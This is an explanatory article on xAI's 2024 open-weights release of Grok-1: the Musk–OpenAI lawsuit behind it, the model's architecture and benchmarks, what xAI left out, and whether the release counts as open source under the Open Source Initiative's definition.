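# Grok-1: xAI's March 2024 open-weights release and how open it was

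## The lawsuit against OpenAI and the promise to open Grok

Grok-1 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023 (called SpaceXAI since 2026), trained the model and released it for anyone to download on 17 March 2024. According to *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), a notice on xAI's website, the model has 314 billion parameters and comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the material, including commercially.

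Seventeen days before the release, Musk sued OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he co-founded in 2015. He complained in part that OpenAI no longer shared its technology. He promised to open Grok while the dispute was in the news.

### What "open" can mean for a model

Most of a language model is a long list of numbers called weights. During training, the model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge quantity of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve later guesses. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Anyone who has the weights and code to run them can use the model on their own computers without asking the developer. Grok-1 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of several parallel sub-networks, so about a quarter of its weights are active at a time.

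A model that has only been through this first stage, called pre-training, is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. It has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. To make a chatbot, developers train the base model further on examples of the behaviour they want, which produces a fine-tuned model. xAI published a checkpoint of the base model from the end of pre-training in October 2023. Data Phoenix pointed out at the time that subscribers to X, Musk's social network, were using a fine-tuned version, which xAI did not include in the release.

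Training code produces a model's weights, and inference code loads and runs them. Someone with only the weights and inference code can run the model but cannot repeat the training or look up what text the developer used.

Open weights are weights that anyone may download, whatever else the developer publishes. "Open source" is a stronger claim, and people disagree about what it means for AI. For ordinary software the meaning is settled, since the source code is what programmers write and change. Weights are closer to the output of a process, and a person who has them cannot see how they were produced. In October 2024, seven months after Grok-1 came out, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition for software, adopted an Open Source AI Definition. It requires developers to also publish training code and detailed information about the training data. In March 2024,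 Musk and most of the reporters who covered him simply wrote "open source".

### From the lawsuit to the release

Grok started as a closed product. xAI introduced the chatbot in November 2023 and offered early access to paying subscribers of X, advertising "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", according to TechTarget's *Elon Musk plans to take xAI chatbot Grok open source*. Outsiders could use the chatbot but do not seem to have known even how large its model was. In March 2024 TechTarget, citing xAI, still described the model as comparable in size to Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. That is less than a quarter of the figure xAI published a few days later.

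Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, had by then been complaining about the company for years. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, he posted that this seemed like "the opposite of open". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reprinted the post when it came up in court. In 2023, he tweeted that OpenAI "was created as an open source" and that this was why it had that name (Fortune, 2023).

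Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, late on Thursday 29 February 2024. He alleged that the company's closeness to Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology free from corporate priorities (Metz, 2024). His lawyers wrote in the complaint that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI told employees in an internal memo that it "categorically disagrees".

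OpenAI responded publicly within a week by publishing old emails. The most relevant to openness is a 2016 email from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist. He wrote that as the organisation got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." In the longer extract that VentureBeat printed, Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment.

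The exchange is awkward for Musk because it shows that, eight years before the suit, he accepted that OpenAI might one day stop publishing its methods. But his one-word reply did not agree to an exclusive arrangement with a very large company, which was the other half of his complaint.

Musk then attacked OpenAI's name. He said he would drop the case if OpenAI called itself "ClosedAI", and on Monday 11 March he posted "OpenAI is a lie", according to Thurrott's *Elon Musk Says xAI’s Grok Chatbot Will Go Open Source This Week*. Early that morning he had also written, "This week, @xAI will open source Grok."

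He did not specify in that post which version or parts of Grok he meant. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI to open-source its Grok language model* (2024) mentioned that developers who open a model often publish the training dataset along with the code. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Shows a Little Self-Awareness, Says Grok Is Going Open Source* anticipated a look at the chatbot's inner workings. xAI met the deadline on Sunday, 17 March, releasing the base model's weights and architecture but not the training dataset or the chatbot's fine-tuned weights.

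### Principle or reply

xAI gave no reason for the release in its announcement. If one takes Musk at his word, he thinks that AI developers ought to share their technology, and in March 2024 he did with his own model what he was asking of OpenAI. A less flattering account is that he was suing a company for being closed while selling a closed chatbot himself, and needed to do something about it quickly. Gizmodo leaned that way, crediting him with some self-awareness and describing the promise as a swipe at OpenAI.

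Musk's record before the suit is some evidence that he acted on principle. He wrote the 2020 post more than two years before he founded xAI, so he cannot have invented the grievance to help his own company. He repeated it under oath in 2026, testifying that he had come up with OpenAI's name, "which means open source" (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). The release also had some substance, because Apache 2.0 let competitors build on Grok-1 without paying and xAI could not take back downloaded copies.

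The timing, however, suggests that the dispute with OpenAI influenced the decision. xAI finished pre-training Grok-1 in October 2023 and kept the weights private for about five months while charging for access to a chatbot built on them. Musk promised to open them eleven days after he filed suit and less than a week after OpenAI published the "yup" email. A belief he had held since at least 2020 does not explain why he acted on it that week.

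The two accounts are compatible, and the dates probably fit a mixture of them best. Musk could have sincerely held his view for years and acted on it only when the lawsuit made inaction embarrassing. What xAI did after the pressure of March 2024 had gone would be better evidence, because a company acting on principle would be expected to open its newer and stronger models too. OpenAI's lawyers asked Musk about this at the trial.

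### The trial of 2026

Musk first sued in state court, then refiled a few months later in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), and Microsoft became a defendant that November. His legal theory changed along the way, and OpenAI complained at one point of a "fourth attempt in less than a year" to reframe the claims. By the time of the trial, openness was one part of a dispute about what had become of a charity, and the jury had to consider whether OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

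Both sides still raised open-sourcing at the trial. In his opening statement in April 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that OpenAI was no longer open source after its 2022 deal with Microsoft (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). William Savitt, for OpenAI, replied that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that the organisation would open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

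Savitt returned to the subject on 30 April, the second day of his cross-examination of Musk. According to Lopatto and Robertson's live report for The Verge, he went through the old email exchanges, including the "yup", and then asked whether Musk had made xAI's own advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said. The Verge's entry is a paraphrase with one short quotation, not a transcript. But The Mendocino Voice separately reported that Musk testified in the same session, under Savitt's questioning, that xAI "has not open-sourced its most current models".

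More than two years after releasing Grok-1, xAI was still keeping its best models closed, and Musk could offer only another promise. This weakens the idea that the 2024 release expressed a standing policy, but does not quite refute it. Sutskever's email, to which Musk had agreed, describes a developer that shares its early work and holds back as its systems grow more powerful. xAI's conduct up to that point fits this description fairly well. OpenAI's conduct fits it too, which is a problem for Musk, and Savitt presumably had this in mind when he put the email and the question about Grok next to each other.

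The lawyers made their closing arguments on 14 May. Molo said that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology, which he said the founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reported that the defence kept its focus on what it depicted as Musk's hypocrisy. Sarah Eddy, who spoke first for OpenAI, asked the jurors whether Musk would not have set up xAI as "a non-profit open source company" if he really believed that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly everything) had to come from one. She said that he had instead "launched it as a for-profit".

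Those words come from the running notes in KTVU's *Live updates*, in which Eddy does not quote Musk's answer about Grok. She argued from the way he had founded xAI, which is a broader point but in one respect a weaker one, because it leaves out that xAI did open a model in 2024. KTVU also noted Altman's account that OpenAI had publicly removed the "open source" mission from its certification in 2022 to avoid speeding up its competitors.

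Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. They therefore did not have to weigh the issues above. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

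Because the jury decided the case on that ground, it made no finding on whether OpenAI had ever owed anyone open source technology, or on what Musk had agreed to in 2016. OpenAI had also raised a defence of "unclean hands", the doctrine that a person who has acted wrongly in a matter cannot ask a court for relief in it, but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors did not reach it. The defence concerned Musk's efforts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, not closed versions of Grok.

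Musk's early complaints are the best evidence that he was sincere about openness, but they also supported the defendants' limitation argument by suggesting that he had known of his grievance for years. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, emphasized the 2020 post in which Musk had called the GPT-3 licence the opposite of open, because its next sentence said that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. "Just remember the tweet," Cohen told the jurors in his closing, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

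Musk said after the verdict that he planned to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit expired is a question of fact. An appeal on that point would again concern when Musk knew of his grievance, with little room to consider what either company had opened.

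## What xAI published and what could be done with it

The Grok-1 package had four parts: a checkpoint of the weights, example code for running the model, a tokenizer and a licence.

### The package and its licence

The checkpoint makes up nearly all of the download. University of Kentucky CAAI's *Grok-1 Weights Released* lists 770 files totalling 296 GB in binary units. That is about 318 GB in decimal units, the size Willison gives in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024). xAI offered the files through BitTorrent, where downloaders share pieces of a file with each other, and through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

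The files contain very little besides the October 2023 weights, which at 8 bits each fill almost all of the 318 GB. That leaves no room for the optimiser state, the running averages that training software keeps while it adjusts the weights. Someone could still train Grok-1 further, but could not resume xAI's own run exactly where it stopped.

xAI wrote the code for JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. A short script loads the checkpoint and continues a test prompt. This is inference code only, as xAI kept its training code to itself. The tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the weights would be useless without it because they only work with that particular vocabulary.

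Musk had promised to "open source" Grok. xAI called Grok-1 an "open-weights model" in the repository's README and on its Hugging Face page. That term is narrower and describes the contents accurately.

Apache 2.0 sets few conditions on the use of those contents. *【马斯克开源GROK-1模型】意味着什么?*, a Chinese-language guide to the release, summarises the terms. Users who redistribute the material must include the licence and copyright notice and state what they changed. The licence provides no warranty or trademark rights. A company could therefore sell a service built on Grok-1 but could not rely on the licence to call it Grok. The licence does not exclude particular users or purposes. Synthedia's *X.ai's Grok-1 Model is Officially Open-Source and Larger Than Expected* contrasted this with Meta's and Google's open models, which came with additional restrictions.

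xAI also added a notice that the licence applies only to the source files in the repository and the weights of Grok-1. As Synthedia pointed out, a user therefore gains no right to other xAI models that share the name, which leaves out the chatbot that X's subscribers were paying for.

### How the model works

Grok-1 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its tokenizer has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. The model looks up a list of 6,144 numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the text. These lists pass through 64 layers, each of which revises them. The model then compares the last list with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to score each possible next token. It can handle 8,192 tokens at once, or about 12 A4 pages according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok-1*.

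Each layer has two stages. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier in the text. The model computes a "query" for the current token, compares it with a "key" for each earlier token, and collects more of the "value" attached to the keys that match best. Units called heads do this in parallel. Grok-1 has 48 query heads but only 8 heads for keys and values, so six query heads share each set of keys and values. This saves memory, because the software has to store the keys and values for the whole text while generating more. At 16 bits per number, they take up about 2 GB for a full context, compared with about 13 GB if each query head had its own set.

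The second stage is the mixture of experts. A small component called the router scores the layer's eight experts for the current token. The two highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by the scores. The router repeats this selection for every token in every layer.

Counting the parameters requires only one more figure, the feed-forward width, which is the size of the list that each expert works with internally. xAI's code sets it to two thirds of the embedding size multiplied by a "widening factor". A factor of 8 gives 32,768, the width that *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists for Grok-1. Each expert has three grids of weights, each measuring 6,144 by 32,768, or about 604 million parameters in total.

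| Part | Calculation | All parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 × 6,144 × 32,768 for each expert; 8 experts (2 used) in 64 layers | 309.2 billion | 77.3 billion |
| Attention | 2 × 6,144 × 6,144 + 2 × 6,144 × 1,024 in each of 64 layers | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Embeddings | 131,072 × 6,144 | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Total | | about 316 billion | about 84 billion |

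The 1,024 in the attention row comes from the 8 key/value heads, each 128 numbers wide. The total is about half a per cent above xAI's 314 billion. *grok-1-hf*, a conversion of the weights by the Hugging Face user keyfan, supports the higher count. It stores each weight in two bytes and takes up 631 GB, which works out to about 315.5 billion weights.

xAI's statement that 25% of the weights are active for a given token is also slightly rounded. Two of eight experts is exactly a quarter, but every token also goes through the attention weights and the embedding table, which brings the share to between 26% and 27%. Published figures of 78 or 79 billion active parameters seem to be a quarter of 314 billion.

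### The hardware it needed and why the code was slow

The mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory use. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so the software has to keep all eight experts in every layer in memory. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, 314 billion parameters take about 314 GB. The files are slightly larger because they also contain scaling factors for converting the 8-bit numbers back to higher precision.

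At the time, the largest common data-centre GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) had 80 GB of memory each. Four of them, with 320 GB in total, could hold the checkpoint with less than 2 GB left for the stored keys and values and everything else. In practice people used eight. Grok-1 was therefore far too large for a home computer, but a university or company could own or rent a server with enough GPUs to run it.

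Even on that server the model ran slowly, because xAI's example code runs all eight experts for each token, although a mixture-of-experts model needs to run only the chosen ones. The code makes two copies of the token's input, one for each chosen expert, multiplies both by the weights of all eight experts, and keeps two of the sixteen results. This is eight times as much expert arithmetic as the model needs. xAI's programmers named the functions that do it "moe_slow_matmul1" and "moe_slow_matmul2".

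xAI's released code is inefficient on purpose. An efficient version would send each token only to its two experts, which usually requires custom kernels (small programs written for a particular kind of processor). xAI said it avoided these so that people could check that the model was correct. The code is therefore a readable reference for anyone writing a faster version, but it is poorly suited to running a service.

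### How well the released model performed

xAI's test prompt is the beginning of a sentence about the answer to life, the universe and everything. When University of Kentucky CAAI ran it, Grok-1 supplied "42" and then drifted into advice about getting a job in the games industry. The testers next asked for a long conversation between a therapist and a client. Grok-1 wrote no conversation and repeated one sentence about how it should end. Claude 3, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5, which had all had chat training, wrote the dialogue without trouble. This is ordinary behaviour for a base model and says little about how much Grok-1 had learned.

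Multiple-choice questions are a fairer test, because the prompt can include solved examples for the model to continue. Asif, Choi and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto used five examples per prompt in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (2024), with questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. The example code was so slow that they tested only three of those subjects.

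| Model | Parameters | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 27.0% | 25.0% | – |
| OPT | 175 billion | 24.4% | 33.0% | – |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.56% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46.0% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.63% | 41% | 44% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Grok-1 clearly beat the two older models in high school mathematics. It led the newer models only in that subject, and Asif and colleagues called the results "underwhelming" for a model that needed so much hardware.

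However, the samples are too small to rank the top three. The high school subject has 270 questions and the other two have 100 each. Grok-1 beat Mixtral by three questions in the high school subject and lost by five and seven in the others. Altogether, Mixtral answered about 201 of 470 correctly, Grok-1 192 and Llama 2 184, and chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The test does show that Grok-1 had no large advantage in these subjects over a model less than a sixth of its size.

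The same team measured how often Grok-1 produced offensive text. They gave it sentence openings to complete from the "Challenging" part of the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic rating tool. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, slightly less toxic than Mixtral at 0.378 but more toxic than GPT-3.5 at 0.255 and GPT-4 at 0.222. Asif and colleagues cautioned that Grok-1 had not had the later training that often reduces toxicity. They also suggested that the level might be intentional, since xAI had advertised Grok's "rebellious streak". That seems unlikely, because xAI was advertising the chatbot, and Mixtral scored higher without being advertised that way.

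xAI's own figures were more flattering. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), published on 3 November, the company gave Grok-1 73% on the whole of MMLU and 63.2% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. GPT-3.5 had 70% and 48.1%, and GPT-4 had 86.4% and 67%. Grok-1 also scored 62.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 23.9% on the harder MATH benchmark.

xAI could not rule out that its training text had included some of these questions, so its staff also graded the model by hand on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics published after they had collected the data. Grok-1 got 59%, against 55% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 68% for GPT-4.

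These numbers may not describe the checkpoint that xAI released. The company wrote that Grok-1 had gone through "many iterations", and did not specify whether it had tested the base model or a fine-tuned one. The Vector Institute's scores of around 40% do not contradict the 73%, because they cover three subjects that are harder than MMLU as a whole. Llama 2 scored 68.9% on all of MMLU in xAI's table and between 36% and 48% on those three subjects.

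Better evidence comes from keyfan, who ran all of MMLU on the converted weights, again with five examples, and got 71.66%. Hardware limits forced keyfan to run the model at 8 bits, which probably lowered the score a little. The 73% therefore appears to come from this checkpoint or one very close to it.

The HumanEval figure remains uncertain. xAI ran that test without giving the model any examples, and fine-tuning on instructions and code could have raised the score considerably. The only other result keyfan published was 52.04% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks for which xAI had given no figure.

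### Ports, compressed versions and fine-tuning

Developers took a lot of interest in the release. By October 2025, about 50,500 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, xAI's Grok-1 repository, and the site hosted about 8,400 copies of it. The company's next most popular repository had 3,600 stars. Most of the users who starred Grok-1 could not have run the model, so a smaller group did the practical work.

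Outside developers first moved Grok-1 from JAX to PyTorch, the library that most AI developers use. HPC-AI Tech's *314 Billion Parameter Grok-1 Inference Accelerated by 3.8x* announced one such port. The company measured the speed-up on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. It makes the software behind the port, so it had an interest in a good result, but xAI's code left plenty of room for improvement. vLLM, a program that runs models efficiently for many users, also includes code for Grok-1.

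A developer called Arki05 published smaller versions of the model for llama.cpp, a program that can run language models on ordinary processors. According to PromptLayer's *Grok-1-GGUF*, they range from 112.4 GB to 259.8 GB. The smallest uses fewer than three bits per parameter, so it would fit in the memory of a large workstation, though such heavy compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

Fine-tuning was harder because training needs much more memory than running a model. ModelScope's *Hands-on Training and Inference with Grok 300B* describes a successful attempt on eight 80 GB GPUs. Two standard ways of spreading Grok-1 across them failed because the model was too large. The team then used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and moved part of the data off the GPUs. They trained Grok-1 on about 10,000 examples to write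 questions about a text.

That shows an outside group could adapt the weights to a task, but the result was not a chatbot. No chat version of Grok-1 from outside xAI seems to have become widely known. On the day of the release, Synthedia had warned that nobody could simply rebrand the model and compete with Grok. It advised companies that wanted a chatbot to start from the versions of Llama 2 or Mistral's models that already followed instructions. The Vector Institute's results gave those companies another reason to do so, since a much smaller model did about as well.

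### Research on the experts

Researchers could also examine the model's internals, which chatbot subscribers could not do. Lo and colleagues used this access to study whether the experts in such models really differ from one another. Synthedia had described experts as sub-models specialised by task, such as translation or mathematics, which is a common way to picture them.

The researchers compared Grok-1 with Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, a Chinese model with many small experts. They first measured how alike the experts' weights were, on a scale where 1 means two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Mixtral's experts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4, while Grok-1's were close to zero. Two experts might contain similar parts in a different order, so the team also rearranged the parts to find the best match. Grok-1's similarity was still around 0.01.

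They then fed in text and changed the code so that all eight experts processed each token, including the six that the router would have ignored. On a short phrase, the outputs of Grok-1's experts were very similar for every token examined. Lo and colleagues called this surprising and guessed that each expert is large enough to learn a bit of everything, so that all eight produce similar outputs in different ways. That explanation is speculative, and a phrase of a few words is weak evidence of how a model handles whole subjects. Still, the result does not fit the idea that one expert handles translation and another handles mathematics.

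The experiment required both the weights and code that the researchers could alter. They did not need the training data, although it would have helped them find out why the experts turned out this way.

### X's recommendation code

The best-known reuse of the code was by Musk's own company X. On 20 January 2026, X published the software that selects posts for its "For You" feed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the accompanying notes, X (2026) stated that the transformer was "ported from the Grok-1 open source release by xAI", with new input embeddings and a change to attention that stops candidate posts from influencing one another's scores. The system predicts whether a user will like, reply to or block a post, whereas Grok-1 predicts the next token.

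X reused the architecture and code, but there is no sign that it reused the weights. In May 2026 X added a small trained model with 2 layers and embeddings of 256 numbers. Grok-1 has 64 layers and embeddings of 6,144 numbers, so this model cannot be Grok-1. The model that ranks posts on the live site may be much larger, and X describes the published code as representative of it, with some exceptions. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says the live feed probably runs on a specialised model rather than the published Grok-1. X keeps its published code in xAI's GitHub account, so it could presumably have used the Grok-1 code even if xAI had never released it.

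## What xAI withheld and how outsiders judged it

Reporters noticed within a day that xAI had not released everything. The Stack's *Musk open-sources 314-billion parameter LLM "Grok" (including weights), but...* (2024) named two omissions, the training code and the datasets. xAI also published no technical paper and withheld the chatbot's fine-tuned weights.

### The missing parts

In its announcement, xAI described the training data only as "a large amount of text data". The model card, a short fact sheet for the chatbot's launch in November 2023, has one more sentence, in which xAI wrote that the data for the "release version" of Grok-1 came from "both the Internet up to Q3 2023" and its AI Tutors, the people who write and grade examples for the company. The release version was the chatbot, so the tutors' examples may have gone only into the fine-tuning. If so, the only source xAI named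 for the public checkpoint's training data was "the Internet".

VentureBeat presumed that the data included users' posts on X. That is plausible, but xAI did not mention X in either description. A writer cannot look up whether xAI used her book. If she prompted the model and it accurately recited a long passage, that would be good evidence that the passage was in the data, but a failure would prove very little. Researchers have the same problem with the benchmark questions they use to test the model, and xAI itself could not rule out that its training data contained them.

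xAI withheld two kinds of code. One kind turned raw text into training data, and what gets discarded at that stage affects what a model learns. The other kind ran the training. xAI described it as a "custom training stack" built with JAX and the programming language Rust, and released none of it, so outsiders cannot see, for example, how xAI got the router to spread its work over eight experts.

xAI could have filled some of these gaps by publishing a technical paper, even without any code. Developers use such papers to report the number of training tokens, the mix of data sources, the training settings and the experiments behind the design. For Grok-1, little is available beyond the timetable in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1* (2024), which puts development at about four months, including two months of training.

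The missing fine-tuned model mattered most to people curious about the chatbot. According to the model card, xAI fine-tuned Grok-1 with "extensive feedback from both humans and the early Grok-0 models" (Grok-0 was an earlier prototype). The Decoder noted that xAI had set up the chatbot to answer "spicy questions" that most other systems would reject. The released weights predate the fine-tuning, so no one could use them to find out why Grok gave a particular answer to such a question. Musk had called his AI "by far the most transparent & truth-seeking", as Euronews reported in April 2024, and the release gave outsiders no good way to test that. The release also lacked the chatbot's connection to live posts on X, which Musk had promoted as a major advantage over rival models, according to VentureBeat.

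### Grok-1 and the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source AI Definition starts from four freedoms that the Open Source Initiative took from the free software movement: to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. People need the system in the form that someone would choose for changing it, which for ordinary software is the source code. For machine learning, Open Source Initiative staff and volunteers settled on three elements: code, parameters (mainly the weights), and information about the data.

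Developers must give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must describe all of the data, including any they cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how they selected, labelled, processed and filtered them. They must also list the data that others can get, free or for a fee, and say where to get them.

| Requirement | What xAI published for Grok-1 | Result |
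|---|---|---|
| Detailed information about all training data | A phrase in the announcement and a sentence in the model card | Fails |
| Code for processing the data and training the model | Nothing | Fails |
| Code for running the model, with its architecture and tokenizer | All of it, under Apache 2.0 | Passes |
| Parameters under approved terms | The final weights, under Apache 2.0 | Passes |

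The pass for parameters is slightly generous, since xAI supplied neither checkpoints from key stages of training nor the final optimiser state. But the definition mentions these only as examples of what a developer might include, and the weights are what most users need.

Grok-1 clearly fails the definition's data requirement. xAI could have met it without releasing texts it had no right to share, as long as it described them properly. Claiming that only the weights are open source would not help, because the definition requires "open source weights" to come with the data information and the code that produced them.

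xAI could have foreseen most of the October 2024 standard when it released Grok-1 in March, so judging the release by that standard is less unfair than it may seem. The Open Source Initiative had put a draft up for public comment on 10 March, a week before the release, and that draft already required training code.

### The Open Source Initiative's verdict

In April, while the Open Source Initiative was still working on a definition for AI, Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, told Euronews that the existing definition for software "does not really apply cleanly to AI systems". Even so, Euronews reported him as saying that models like Musk's could not count as open source because their developers did not disclose the training data. He was concerned about copyright and about biases in the data that outsiders could not check.

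Euronews also reported that companies don't name their sources because doing so exposes them to copyright lawsuits and may give away trade secrets. Maffulli expected companies to keep withholding this information until the law became clearer. He said the Open Source Initiative had no "strong powers to enforce" its definition, but that it helped people identify false advertising. If he meant Grok, the charge of false advertising fits Musk's posts better than xAI's announcement, which used the phrase "open release" but never "open source".

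Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, was harsher. He said in *Musk's xAI Open Sourcing Grok-1 Adds to Transparency Debate* that Musk "really isn't very open in practice". Enderle guessed that Grok was not ready and that Musk wanted to make an impression, but he did not point to anything missing from the release.

In May 2024, volunteers recruited by the Open Source Initiative formally reviewed 13 AI systems whose developers described them as open. Victor Lu, an independent database consultant, and Karsten Wade of Open Community Architects reviewed Grok. According to the Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, the reviewers looked for a legal document, such as a licence, for each of eleven required components, then judged whether it gave people the right to use, study, modify and share that component.

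The volunteers' reviews went badly. Documents were scattered across repositories, reports and blog posts, and most of the review sheets had many blanks. Developers had helped with four systems earlier in the year, but none helped review the seven that the volunteers added in May, including Grok. The organisers asked developers to fill in the blanks, but one participant in the online discussion predicted that xAI, Meta and Mistral would not. The organisers later reported that they had made little further progress without the developers.

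In the Open Source Initiative's final report on the process, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would pass with a different licence. Llama 2, Phi-2, Mixtral and "Grok (X/Twitter whatever)" failed because they "lack required components". Grok-1's problem was roughly the reverse of BLOOM's, since it had an open licence but was missing components. The list was not written very carefully, as it attributes Grok to X rather than xAI.

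There are better reasons to be cautious about the result. According to the same report, most volunteers could not complete their reviews or reach a conclusion. They also worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 of the definition, and the wording changed before version 1.0. Draft 0.0.8, for example, listed details about data only as examples of what a developer might provide. Most of those details later became compulsory, so the change did not make the definition any easier for Grok-1 to meet.

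A more basic problem is that the Open Source Initiative was also using the models to test the definition. Its staff wanted to know whether they could drop the requirement for the training dataset itself and still have Pythia qualify while Grok, Phi and Llama did not. They had therefore decided that Grok should not qualify before Lu and Wade opened their spreadsheet. If Grok had passed, the staff would presumably have concluded that the draft needed more work.

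The listing is therefore weak as independent evidence about Grok-1. The Open Source Initiative itself calls the results part of a learning process and "not certifications of any kind" in its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It has since decided to stop reviewing individual systems and review only legal documents. This matters little for Grok-1, because so much is missing from xAI's package that anyone can compare it with the final definition and reach the same answer without relying on the volunteers.

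### Whether weights and a free licence are enough

A defender of the release could reject the definition altogether, arguing that people usually change a language model by training its existing weights further. ModelScope's team did that with Grok-1 without xAI's data or training code. VentureBeat similarly wrote that the lack of training data "doesn't really matter for using the model" because xAI had already trained it. The Decoder called Grok-1 "fully Open Source" and noted in the same update that xAI would not comment on the data.

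The Open Source Initiative accepts part of this argument. In its FAQ, it agrees that training data is not necessarily what practitioners use to modify a finished model, which is one of its reasons for not demanding the full dataset. But it wants outsiders to be able to start from the same position as the original developer, for example to remove a questionable source from the data and retrain, or to rebuild the system using only public text. Fine-tuning is no substitute because it builds on whatever the model learned in pre-training. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the organisation argues that without the data information and code, the original developer's decisions become defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

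A published training recipe would be useful even though hardly anyone could afford to retrain the full 314-billion-parameter model. A university could try the recipe on a much smaller model, and others could read it to see what xAI had filtered out. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum made a comparison with Linux. The participant was not a kernel developer but had compiled kernels, and wanted to know that people could rebuild an "open source" model and that some were doing so.

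Other critics think the definition is too lenient. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, criticised it the week it came out in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024). He objected that the public still could not reproduce qualifying systems, because developers did not have to publish the training sets. He blamed the Open Source Initiative for deciding in advance that some existing system had to pass, which in his view favoured companies that stood to gain from the label.

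Kühn was less certain about what should replace it. He called publicly available, freely licensed training sets the ideal, but wrote that he did not yet know whether they were the only acceptable answer. He thought it would take at least a decade to work out where to draw the line. Until then, he wanted the Open Source Initiative to reissue the text as recommendations, and he announced that he would run for its board to make that happen.

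The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, and a text in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, defended the compromise on similar grounds and said it was working to make open datasets more common.

This dispute is about models such as Pythia and T5, and its outcome does not affect Grok-1's status. A model that fails the Open Source Initiative's test for lack of information would also fail Kühn's. Grok-1 would qualify as open source only if weights and a free licence were sufficient. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to run the model, fine-tune it or sell a service built on it, but much less convincing for someone who wants to study how the model came to be as it is.

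xAI had plenty of company in leaving the data out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the definition requires. The comparison is a little muddled, since Mozilla printed the ten points of the older software definition beside it, and those do not mention training data. But the finding agrees with the Open Source Initiative's 2024 list, where most of the systems that passed came from research groups. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Full disclosure is possible, then, although the best-known developers rarely choose it.

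Licences vary more, and the Open Source Initiative found that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had approved ones. Grok-1 also has an approved licence, but the next model xAI opened does not.

### xAI's later releases

In August 2025, Musk announced that Grok 2.5, xAI's best model of 2024, was now open source. xAI's download page lists it as Grok 2. The weights are about 500 GB and need eight GPUs with more than 40 GB of memory each. xAI describes them as "a post-trained model", meaning it had already fine-tuned them. This time, users got a model that could hold a conversation, which was one of the things missing from the Grok-1 release.

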